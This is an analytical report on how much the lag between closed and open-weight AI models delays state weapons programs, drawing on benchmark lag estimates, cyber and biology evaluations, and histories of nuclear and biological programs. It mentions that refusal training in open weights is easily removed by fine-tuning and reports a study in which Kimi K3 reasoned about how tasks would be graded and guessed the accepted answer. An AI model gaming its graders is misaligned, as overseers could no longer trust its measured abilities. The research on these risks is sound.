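# What a Lag of Months Between Closed and Open AI Models Is Worth Against State Weapons Programs

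## Open models, closed models and state weapons programs

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it in private. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. The best open models trail the best closed ones by somewhere between three months and a year. One argument for keeping open models behind is that the lag denies the newest AI to government programs to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This argument is hard to judge because such programs run for years, and often for decades. A delay of a few months may matter little over that time, but it may also matter a great deal if the weapon could kill on a large scale.

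### What publication changes

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to input. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts a model as open-weight once the public can download its parameters, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Access ranges from models that only a company's own staff can use, through paid services, to a full release of weights, code and data. The developer's control depends on whether the weights can be downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can still update its filters, monitor how customers use it, cut off a customer or shut the whole system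 down. Once the weights have been downloaded, the developer can do none of these things to the downloaded copy.

A company can also release a closed model later, but it cannot recall one it has already released, because copies are on machines it neither owns nor knows about. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta, whose licence explicitly prohibited military use but whose open models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

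Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo that training, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse of the most advanced open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This makes amateurs less of a worry, but a state that can staff a weapons laboratory can also hire machine-learning engineers. Built-in refusals therefore do little to hold back a state that has the weights.

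To use a closed model, a state's scientists have to send their questions to a company's computers, usually abroad and under some identity, and the company may read, refuse or report those questions. A state that cares about secrecy therefore has good reason to prefer a model it can run on its own computers. The lag keeps such a state from using the best AI privately and without supervision.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date; the public frontier excludes those that laboratories have not released. The lag is the time between when a closed model reaches a given level of capability and when an open model reaches the same level. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research group Epoch AI, though the answer depends on what one measures.

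### A state program beside a terrorist plot

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines a state biological weapons program as an effort, approved by a country's leadership, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for possible use as a weapon. Such a program would probably include research or testing, production sites, military training and doctrine, or actual use. Here, "state program" also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, and means a government's organized effort to develop, produce or keep any of the three.

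A government that built its first weapon decades ago and still maintains the capability has a weapons program, but no AI policy can delay a capability it already has. A lag between closed and open models could at most slow the next version.

Most public discussion of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is about adversaries much smaller than a state. Zhang collected descriptions of possible attackers from the safety policies of twelve AI developers. For these weapons, the policies mention people with undergraduate science degrees, small teams, experts, "terrorists" and, in a few cases, well-resourced groups. None of the quoted passages on these weapons mentions a state, although Google DeepMind does mention states in discussing cyberattacks.

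Small groups and national programs are far apart on the scales Zhang proposes for describing attackers. Near the bottom is a cluster of two to four people who do everything themselves, with less than $1,000 and publicly available equipment. At the top is an institution of a hundred or more people, with over $10 million, large permanent facilities, several parallel lines of work and records that remain when any one person leaves. A national program belongs at the top on every count. The difference is least clear for patience, because a small extremist cell can also be willing to wait. Still, Zhang's longest time category begins at six months, which is long for a plot and roughly the length of the lag. By contrast, the U.S. State Department dates North Korea's biological weapons capabilities to the 1960s at the latest.

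Unlike a terrorist cell, a state weapons program doesn't have to hide from the police of its own country. It hides from foreign intelligence services and inspectors, often behind legitimate research. The U.S. State Department says Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the old Soviet biological program. The department also judges that Iran's leaders could turn permitted work on public health and biodefense to weapons on demand, but it does not know whether anyone has ordered scientists to preserve that option.

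All this affects uplift, the improvement in performance from using AI. Zhang reasons that people with deep expertise need only marginal help from a model, while novices may depend on it for tasks that experts find routine. States employ experts, so on this reasoning their uplift would be small. But a marginal gain for a capable team may matter more than a large gain for an incapable one. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This acknowledgment reflects the limits of testing and does not establish whether the model would speed up such a program, or by how much.

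### The treaties and the accusations

Three treaties cover these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy or convert any they hold. The convention has 189 member countries and no independent body to inspect them, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

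The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, last reviewed in November 2024, lists 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. The other members agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs. Enriching uranium does not by itself break the treaty, so a state can come fairly close to a weapon while complying with it.

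Each year the US government publishes its view of who is breaking these agreements. The 2025 edition covers conduct in 2024. A separate report on chemical weapons, the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), covers 2023. Both reports distinguish findings of non-compliance from cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

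| State | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive program | Retains an undeclared program | Recognized nuclear-armed state |
| North Korea | Has an offensive program | Outside the convention | Announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003; last tested a weapon in 2017 |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Maintains a program that includes incapacitating agents | Made no weapon in 2024, but violated its safeguards duties |
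| China | Had a program until at least the late 1980s; current toxin research raises concern | US cannot certify compliance | Recognized nuclear-armed state |

The U.S. State Department also found Burma in breach for never declaring a chemical program from the 1980s, and Syria in breach under Bashar al-Assad. The judgment on Iran's nuclear work predates the Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025.

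The governments concerned reject most of this. China maintains that it has never had an active biological weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of official positions. It declared a small chemical program in 1997, and the OPCW has since verified its dismantlement. Iran has publicly renounced biological weapons and condemned chemical ones, and in March 2024 it insisted that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities to the IAEA. North Korea openly acknowledges its nuclear weapons but denies the allegation about biological weapons. In December 2017, a foreign ministry institute declared that the country opposes developing and possessing biological weapons, The Korea Post reported, citing the North's state news agency.

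Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a large offensive program while belonging to the convention. The foreign ministry has since said that Russia strictly adheres to the convention, according to RFE/RL. At the United Nations, Vorontsov (2025) called it a pillar of international security in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. Russia has also accused the United States of biological weapons research at American-funded laboratories near Russia's borders, which the Pentagon denies.

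The American assessments call for some caution, because the United States is a rival of all four states in the table and part of the evidence is in classified annexes. The Arms Control Association's survey contains several accusations that did not hold up. Inspectors found nothing to support two decades of claims about a Libyan biological program, and a 2003 American charge against Cuba had faded by 2010. The survey also shows that denials can be false. Syria denied for years that it had a chemical program, but the OPCW later oversaw the destruction of 1,308 metric tons of declared material. The chemical findings on Russia have some outside support. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Moscow of habitually using prohibited chemicals. The biological findings are harder to check because no inspectorate could settle them, so they are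 best read as one government's serious and partly secret judgment.

The 2025 assessments mention AI only briefly. The U.S. State Department thinks China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, but probably can use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. If that is right, access to equipment limits China more than access to AI does. The department also notes that a 2024 partnership treaty between Russia and North Korea lists biology and artificial intelligence among the fields for joint research.

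### Two views of a few months

One view is that the lag is trivial against a state. If a program needs ten years and the lag is eight months, the weapon would arrive only about 7 percent later even if every month of lag caused a month of delay. The real delay would probably be smaller, because the state has specialists and can use last year's open model in the meantime. Russia and North Korea may have no first weapon left to delay, since the United States judges that both already have biological weapons programs capable of producing agents. Someone who holds this view can still favor restricting open models because of terrorists, while thinking that state programs add little to the case.

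The opposing view is that a delay should be measured by how long the world goes without the weapon and how much harm the weapon would threaten in that time, not as a percentage. A hypothetical weapon might have a 1 percent chance per year of being used in an attack that would kill a million people. Each month of delay would then save about 830 lives on average, and eight months would save about 6,700, whether the program took ten years or forty.

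A delay also leaves time for events, such as a change of government, that may end a weapons program before it is finished. Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in 2025 its successor promised to help dismantle what was left of Syria's chemical program, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

This second view is strengthened by the fact that publication can't be undone. A company can later release a model it withheld by mistake, but it can't take back one it has released. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that, for open models in general, the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake.

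The calculation of lives saved is incomplete because it starts from a month of delay to the weapon, which is not the same as a month of lag between two AI models. The percentage argument is also incomplete, because a delay that is a small fraction of a long program can still save many lives. Both sides need to know how much delay a given lag causes. That depends on the size of the lag in the abilities weapons work would actually use, the share of the work that AI can shorten, and whether that work lies on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the earliest possible finish.

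The state's other ways of getting a capable model matter as much. It might train its own, steal a closed one or download an open one released abroad. Some of the strongest open models, such as those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, already come from China. Any delay that remains despite these alternatives is worth more if defenders use it to prepare.

Restricting open models to preserve the lag sacrifices some of their benefits. Tse and colleagues list several: outside scrutiny of AI systems, safety research that needs direct access to the weights, private use on local machines, cheaper innovation, and less concentration of power in a few companies and countries. Defenders also benefit, since they can adapt open models and run them on their own infrastructure. If AI saves no time on the weapons program's critical path, or if the state has an equally good substitute, restriction brings these losses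 without delaying the program.

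## How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the lag start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many models attempt. The tester takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because testers choose different benchmarks and differ in how strictly they define catching up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave only an upper limit of a year.

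### From scores to months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

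The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes open models look closest to closed ones. Raschka's release-day figures are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

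The release date can also be ambiguous, since a company may offer a model as a service before it publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. For a state that wants to run a model in secret, the lag lasts until the weights are published.

Open models trailed leading models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the last date on which no leading model had been clearly better. Averaging over many days keeps the result from depending on which day is measured. Epoch measured ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

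That figure depends on what "clearly better" means. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch applied a stricter rule, requiring the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model in 2024. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two estimates average the lag differently.

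Small open models trail the frontier by more than large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. A state with its own data center would not be limited to models of that size.

All these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's best open model can match. A policy of keeping open models behind depends more on how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until those developers have matched it.

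### Tests that developers have not seen

The measured lag can depend heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own published results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the same model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, with performance similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

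DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to nine before it saw the results. Two of the nine used questions that are not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, relative to the American models, on those two and on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but the two comparisons come out nearly the same because the strongest Chinese models it tested had open weights.

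A similar difference appears across a wider set of tests. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind the closed frontier on nine public benchmarks, compared with roughly eight to ten months on eight private ones. Epoch AI also cautions that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, its four-month estimate is too low.

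Tuning of this kind can be deliberate, or it can happen because test questions leak into the training data. The biology software company LatchBio found signs of it in Kimi K3 and described them in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, which analyzed 2,544 runs of the model on biological data analysis. In about 61 percent of them, the model's written reasoning referred to how the task was built or would be graded. The figure was 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 to 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In some runs, Kimi K3 guessed which answer the grader would accept and then looked for a method that would produce it.

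This habit did not help on LatchBio's tests, where runs that mentioned grading tended to score lower. It could help on a test whose answers are easier to guess. LatchBio also suspects that other models do the same but write about it less, so the comparison may exaggerate how unusual Kimi K3 is.

Private tests can instead overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese open model through another company rather than on the developer's servers, and a faulty setup there would lower the model's score. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers it had set up itself and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month figure.

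The estimated lag was shorter for the next strong open model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have meant a lag of two months or less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

### Cyber tests and long tasks

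Government testers have studied cyberattack skills more closely than any other dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts at each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

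AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network without human help. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

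AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the result from network simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The results also do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it cannot carry out a long plan.

Other testers also found that open models do worse on long tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, put GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability in the range of leading closed models from around the start of 2026. But the model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, although it often got through the early stages. Weapons programs consist of long projects, so a lag measured on short questions probably understates the lag they would experience.

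Evaluations of a single model can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena's rankings, which are based on users' preferences and placed Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at building the visible parts of websites. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

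The institutes did not convert this into months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi judged the model to be at least four months behind overall and probably six. Raschka's index gives a lag of 95 days. The estimates range from "erased" to six months mostly because the observers measured different things. Comparing two web pages side by side, for example, does not test whether a model can finish a 20-hour job.

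Kimi K3 was still an advance for open models. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 on average, but UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models finished it in six or seven out of ten.

Two other estimates for cyber skills are close to AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Because the tests differ, this result doesn't contradict the narrowing that AISI saw, but it is no evidence that the narrowing has continued.

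Every figure so far compares open models with the best publicly released closed models. Epoch AI and Raschka both note that laboratories may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the full lag longer. Those models could give defenders more time to prepare if the laboratories share them early, but they matter less for what a state could obtain without open models, since outside customers cannot use them.

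### The same lag can hide different gaps

The capability gap is how much better the closed model is than the open one. Its size depends on how fast the frontier moved during the lag, so the number of months alone does not show it.

CAISI estimates the gap with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so a given difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales ability so that a 200-point increase triples the odds.

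On this scale GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 would have about a 58 percent chance on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 10 percent chance of solving, and about a 93 percent chance on one where DeepSeek's chance was 50 percent.

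Results on individual tests vary widely around that average. CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model with overall ability close to DeepSeek's.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (closed) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GPT-5.4 mini (small, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% | 41% |
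| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 46% | No result |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| High-school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Combined ability, in points | 1260 | 800 | 749 |

The gap nearly disappears on FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and the open model 74 percent. GPT-5.5 therefore had only about 1.3 times the odds of success, compared with about five times on the hacking challenges. The contrast with the twelvefold figure is partly statistical, because that figure applies to a single task of fixed difficulty, and a test that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones will show a smaller difference in total scores. The combined figure also gives equal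 weight to five fields, including cyber and software, where the open model was much weaker.

FrontierScience scores are weak evidence that open models have almost caught up in science, which is closer to weapons work than software is. Models of very different strength score within a few points of each other on the test, so it cannot show much about the gap between them. GPT-5.4 mini is far weaker than GPT-5.5 at hacking and programming, yet it also scored 74 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which is about 200 points stronger than DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, scored 72 percent.

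The test is also narrow. CAISI used the part of FrontierScience made up of science-olympiad problems with short answers. The margin of error was about three points on each score. Good results show that a model can solve hard exam questions, but they are not evidence that it could plan a year of experiments or work out why one failed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the public software test in the table but fell 34 points short on the private one. Training for public benchmarks may again be a cause, but it is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, and the private test seems to separate strong models from weak ones better.

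The speed of progress determines what a month of lag is worth. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points corresponded to about eight months, and at that pace the odds of success on a given task triple every three and a half months. Lyptus Research measured progress by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks a model can complete. That time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also put the lag at 5.7 months, so the best open models should handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

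If progress speeds up, open models can be fewer months behind closed ones yet further behind in capability. Zvi made this point about Kimi K3, which trailed by fewer months than earlier open models, although "the months are denser now". In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. The institute warns that its estimate of a four to seven month lag does not predict when, or whether, open models will match those jumps.

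### Biology and chemistry

The evidence on the lag is thinnest in the fields that matter most for biological and chemical weapons. No public estimate for these fields is as detailed as the cyber studies, and the partial estimates measure different things.

The earliest comparison comes from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before release. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But this was a single test, and closed models have improved a great deal since.

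LatchBio's results for Kimi K3 are the closest thing to a recent measurement of the lag. LatchBio found that Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released a little over five months earlier, on nearly all of its benchmarks for drug development and the analysis of large biological data sets. The benchmarks consisted of short data-analysis tasks on a computer and did not involve laboratory work with pathogens.

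Two safety organizations have given rougher figures. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The biosecurity group SecureBio puts closed models about four months ahead in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. SecureBio does not show how it arrived at this number, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, so it may not be a biological measurement at all.

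A better estimate should be possible from SecureBio's public dashboard of biology scores, which has an index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's. SecureBio gave no lag between open and closed models when it announced the dashboard. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer biological questions and in how much detail, but did not score whether the answers were correct.

Closed models often refuse test questions, which makes the lag hard to measure. After testing early versions of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported that Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90 percent of the questions on a SecureBio test about especially dangerous pathogens, and GPT-5.4 had refused 35 percent. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the closed model looks less capable than it is and the lag looks too short. If the tester drops them, the score depends only on the questions the model answered, which may be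 easier or harder than the rest. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by switching off its biological content filter for SecureBio's tests, but public users cannot do that.

The choice of biology test matters as well. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judges SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test far more informative about real danger than two other common benchmarks, because it asks about the practical knowledge that laboratory work with viruses requires. One of the others tests hazardous knowledge with textbook-style questions, and the other covers general biology. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 answered 52 percent of the virology questions correctly, more than any human expert who took the test. A lag measured on this test would be more useful than one measured on general science exams, but it would apply only to answering questions, not to doing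 laboratory work.

There is even less evidence for chemistry. FrontierScience and GPQA both mix chemistry with physics and biology, and CAISI reports a single score for all three subjects. The public estimates do not include a separate lag for chemical or nuclear weapons work.

The cyber results can't fill this gap. AISI states, with good reason, that its findings do not support inferences about other capabilities. Developers can train a model on very large numbers of hacking tasks because the tasks take place entirely on computers and a program can check at once whether an attack worked. Laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, and it is often unclear why one failed.

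The biological lag might be shorter than the cyber lag, because every developer can train on the same published papers and textbooks, or longer, if closed developers have better access to expert help and unpublished laboratory data. The estimate of four to eight months comes from tests of other capabilities, so it may not hold for biological or chemical weapons work.

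## How long state programs take and what holds them up

State weapons programs have taken from three years to more than thirty, and many ended without a weapon. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, was the fastest. The United States committed to building the bomb in 1942 and tested one in 1945. Libya began a nuclear weapons project in 1970 and gave it up in 2003 without having built a weapon.

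The nuclear dates below come from *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. He counts from a government's decision to seek a bomb until its first successful test, its first usable weapons or the end of the attempt. The outcomes of the biological programs come from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), as she discusses it with Eden, Egert and colleagues in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). The dates of those programs are approximate. Biopreparat was a nominally civilian agency that ran much of the secret Soviet biological program after the 1972 treaty.

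| Program | Start | End point | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, nuclear (Manhattan Project) | 1942 | 1945 | 3 years | Weapon |
| South Africa, nuclear | 1974 | 1979 | 5 years | Weapon |
| Pakistan, nuclear | 1972 | 1990 | 18 years | Weapon |
| North Korea, nuclear | 1980 | 2009 | 29 years | Weapon |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | No weapon |
| Libya, nuclear | 1970 | 2003 | 33 years | No weapon |
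| Soviet Union, biological (under Biopreparat) | Early 1970s | Early 1990s | About 20 years | Weapons using known agents, none using genetically engineered ones |
| Iraq, biological | Mid-1980s | 1991 | About 6 years | No weapon able to cause mass casualties |
| South Africa, biological and chemical (Project Coast) | Early 1980s | Early 1990s | About 10 years | Assassination weapons only |

Some of these lengths depend on what counts as finishing. Pakistan had usable weapons in 1990 but did not test one until 1998, and counting up to the test would make its project 26 years long. North Korea's first test, in 2006, failed, so Hymans uses the second, in 2009. The Soviet biological program was already about half a century old when Biopreparat took over much of it.

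### Years on the calendar and years of work

The length of a program overstates how much technical work it needed, because programs pause, change direction and lose their leaders' attention. The American biological weapons program ran for almost three decades, until 1969, but was generally a low priority. Eden and colleagues describe repeated reorganizations and projects that stopped and started as support came and went. In Libya, inspectors who arrived after 2003 found much of the imported nuclear equipment still in its packing crates.

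Secrecy also causes pauses. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the mere prospect of an inspection or police visit could make programs in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo stop work temporarily and move their equipment.

A government may also choose to stop short of a weapon. Hymans dates the start of Iran's pursuit of a bomb to 1985, and Iran still had none in 2024. Those 39 years reflect Iran's political choices and outside pressure as well as technical difficulty, and nobody can tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

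Hymans's count also understates how long programs take, though this error is smaller. Most states that began a nuclear weapons project after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, and the count leaves that experience out. It also stops at the first weapon, when a state that wants an arsenal still has years of work ahead.

A lag of eight months is 2 percent of the length of Libya's 33-year program but 22 percent of the three years the Manhattan Project took. The Manhattan Project is the better guide to how long the work takes when a rich country gives it high priority, though even its managers had to compete with other wartime projects for money and materials. Few states could match its resources, so for most of them the work takes somewhere between three and 33 years.

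### Why later nuclear projects took longer

According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), seven states began nuclear weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Ten more began in 1970 or later. Only three of those succeeded, taking about 17 years on average, while six gave up and the outcome of Iran's project was still undecided. Of the six that gave up, only Iraq had made much progress. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek) also counts 17 programs and ten successes, and adds that 31 countries at least explored the idea.

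Most analysts had expected weapons programs to get faster, since the science was getting older and more widely known. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear program who thought that any well-industrialized country with enough talent, money and determination could have a bomb less than three years after deciding to build one.

The average of 17 years comes from only three countries, which took 5, 18 and 29 years, so it is not a useful forecast for any particular state. The figures are still good evidence that later projects often failed or took a long time, although South Africa, at five years, was faster than the average for the early projects. Hymans calls all such lists unreliable because governments hide what they did, but he finds the same trend in the other lists available.

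He attributes this to management. A nuclear project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers who cooperate, think for themselves and admit mistakes. Leaders encourage this by leaving technical decisions to them. Leaders of the early projects mostly did so, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, where the physicists kept a good deal of independence. Many later projects belonged to governments with weak institutions, whose leaders tried to speed up the work with threats and rewards but slowed it down.

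Hymans describes Iraq's case in the most detail. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear program. He made scientists compete against each other, so they repeated work colleagues had already done, and he demanded changes of approach that made earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked the head of one team how long an important machine would take. The man thought two years but said one because he was afraid of Kamel, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and a costly part broke in its first test.

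After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors who came after the 1991 Gulf War were shocked by how many well-equipped secret sites they found. Hymans thinks a motivated and professional team could probably have built a bomb with that equipment within a couple of years. He rejects the common view that Iraq was months away from a weapon when the war began.

Hymans finds several other explanations incomplete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments tightened export controls and inspections, but the slowdown had begun at least 20 years earlier. Lack of money also fits poorly, since China's project did well during a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Weak commitment from leaders can't fully explain the slowdown either, because France built its bomb with only lukewarm political support. Hymans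 adds that leaders often lose interest after a project starts going badly, so weak commitment may result from failure.

His own explanation depends on the quality of a state's institutions, which he concedes is hard to measure. Anyone who already knows that a project failed is also more likely to judge that it was badly managed. The later states differed from the earlier ones in several ways, and seventeen cases are too few to isolate the effect of management. For example, many of the countries best able to build a bomb had done so by 1970, which left a weaker group to try afterwards.

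Even so, Iraq's delays are hard to explain by a lack of technical knowledge. If fear and confusion caused them, better technical advice would have saved little time. This argument applies less to states with strong scientific institutions. The Soviet Union needed four years to build its first bomb and China nine, so Hymans's later averages are no reason to expect a new Russian or Chinese program to be slow.

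### Biological programs with ample money

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that biological weapons are harder to develop than their reputation as a cheap, easy alternative to nuclear weapons suggests. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalled that American scientists felt they needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons. They had started with no weapons experience, although universities such as Harvard and MIT helped them.

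The Soviet institute Vector opened in the 1970s with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. Its staff spent the first five years learning the skills needed for weapons work, even though scientists from an existing weapons facility trained them.

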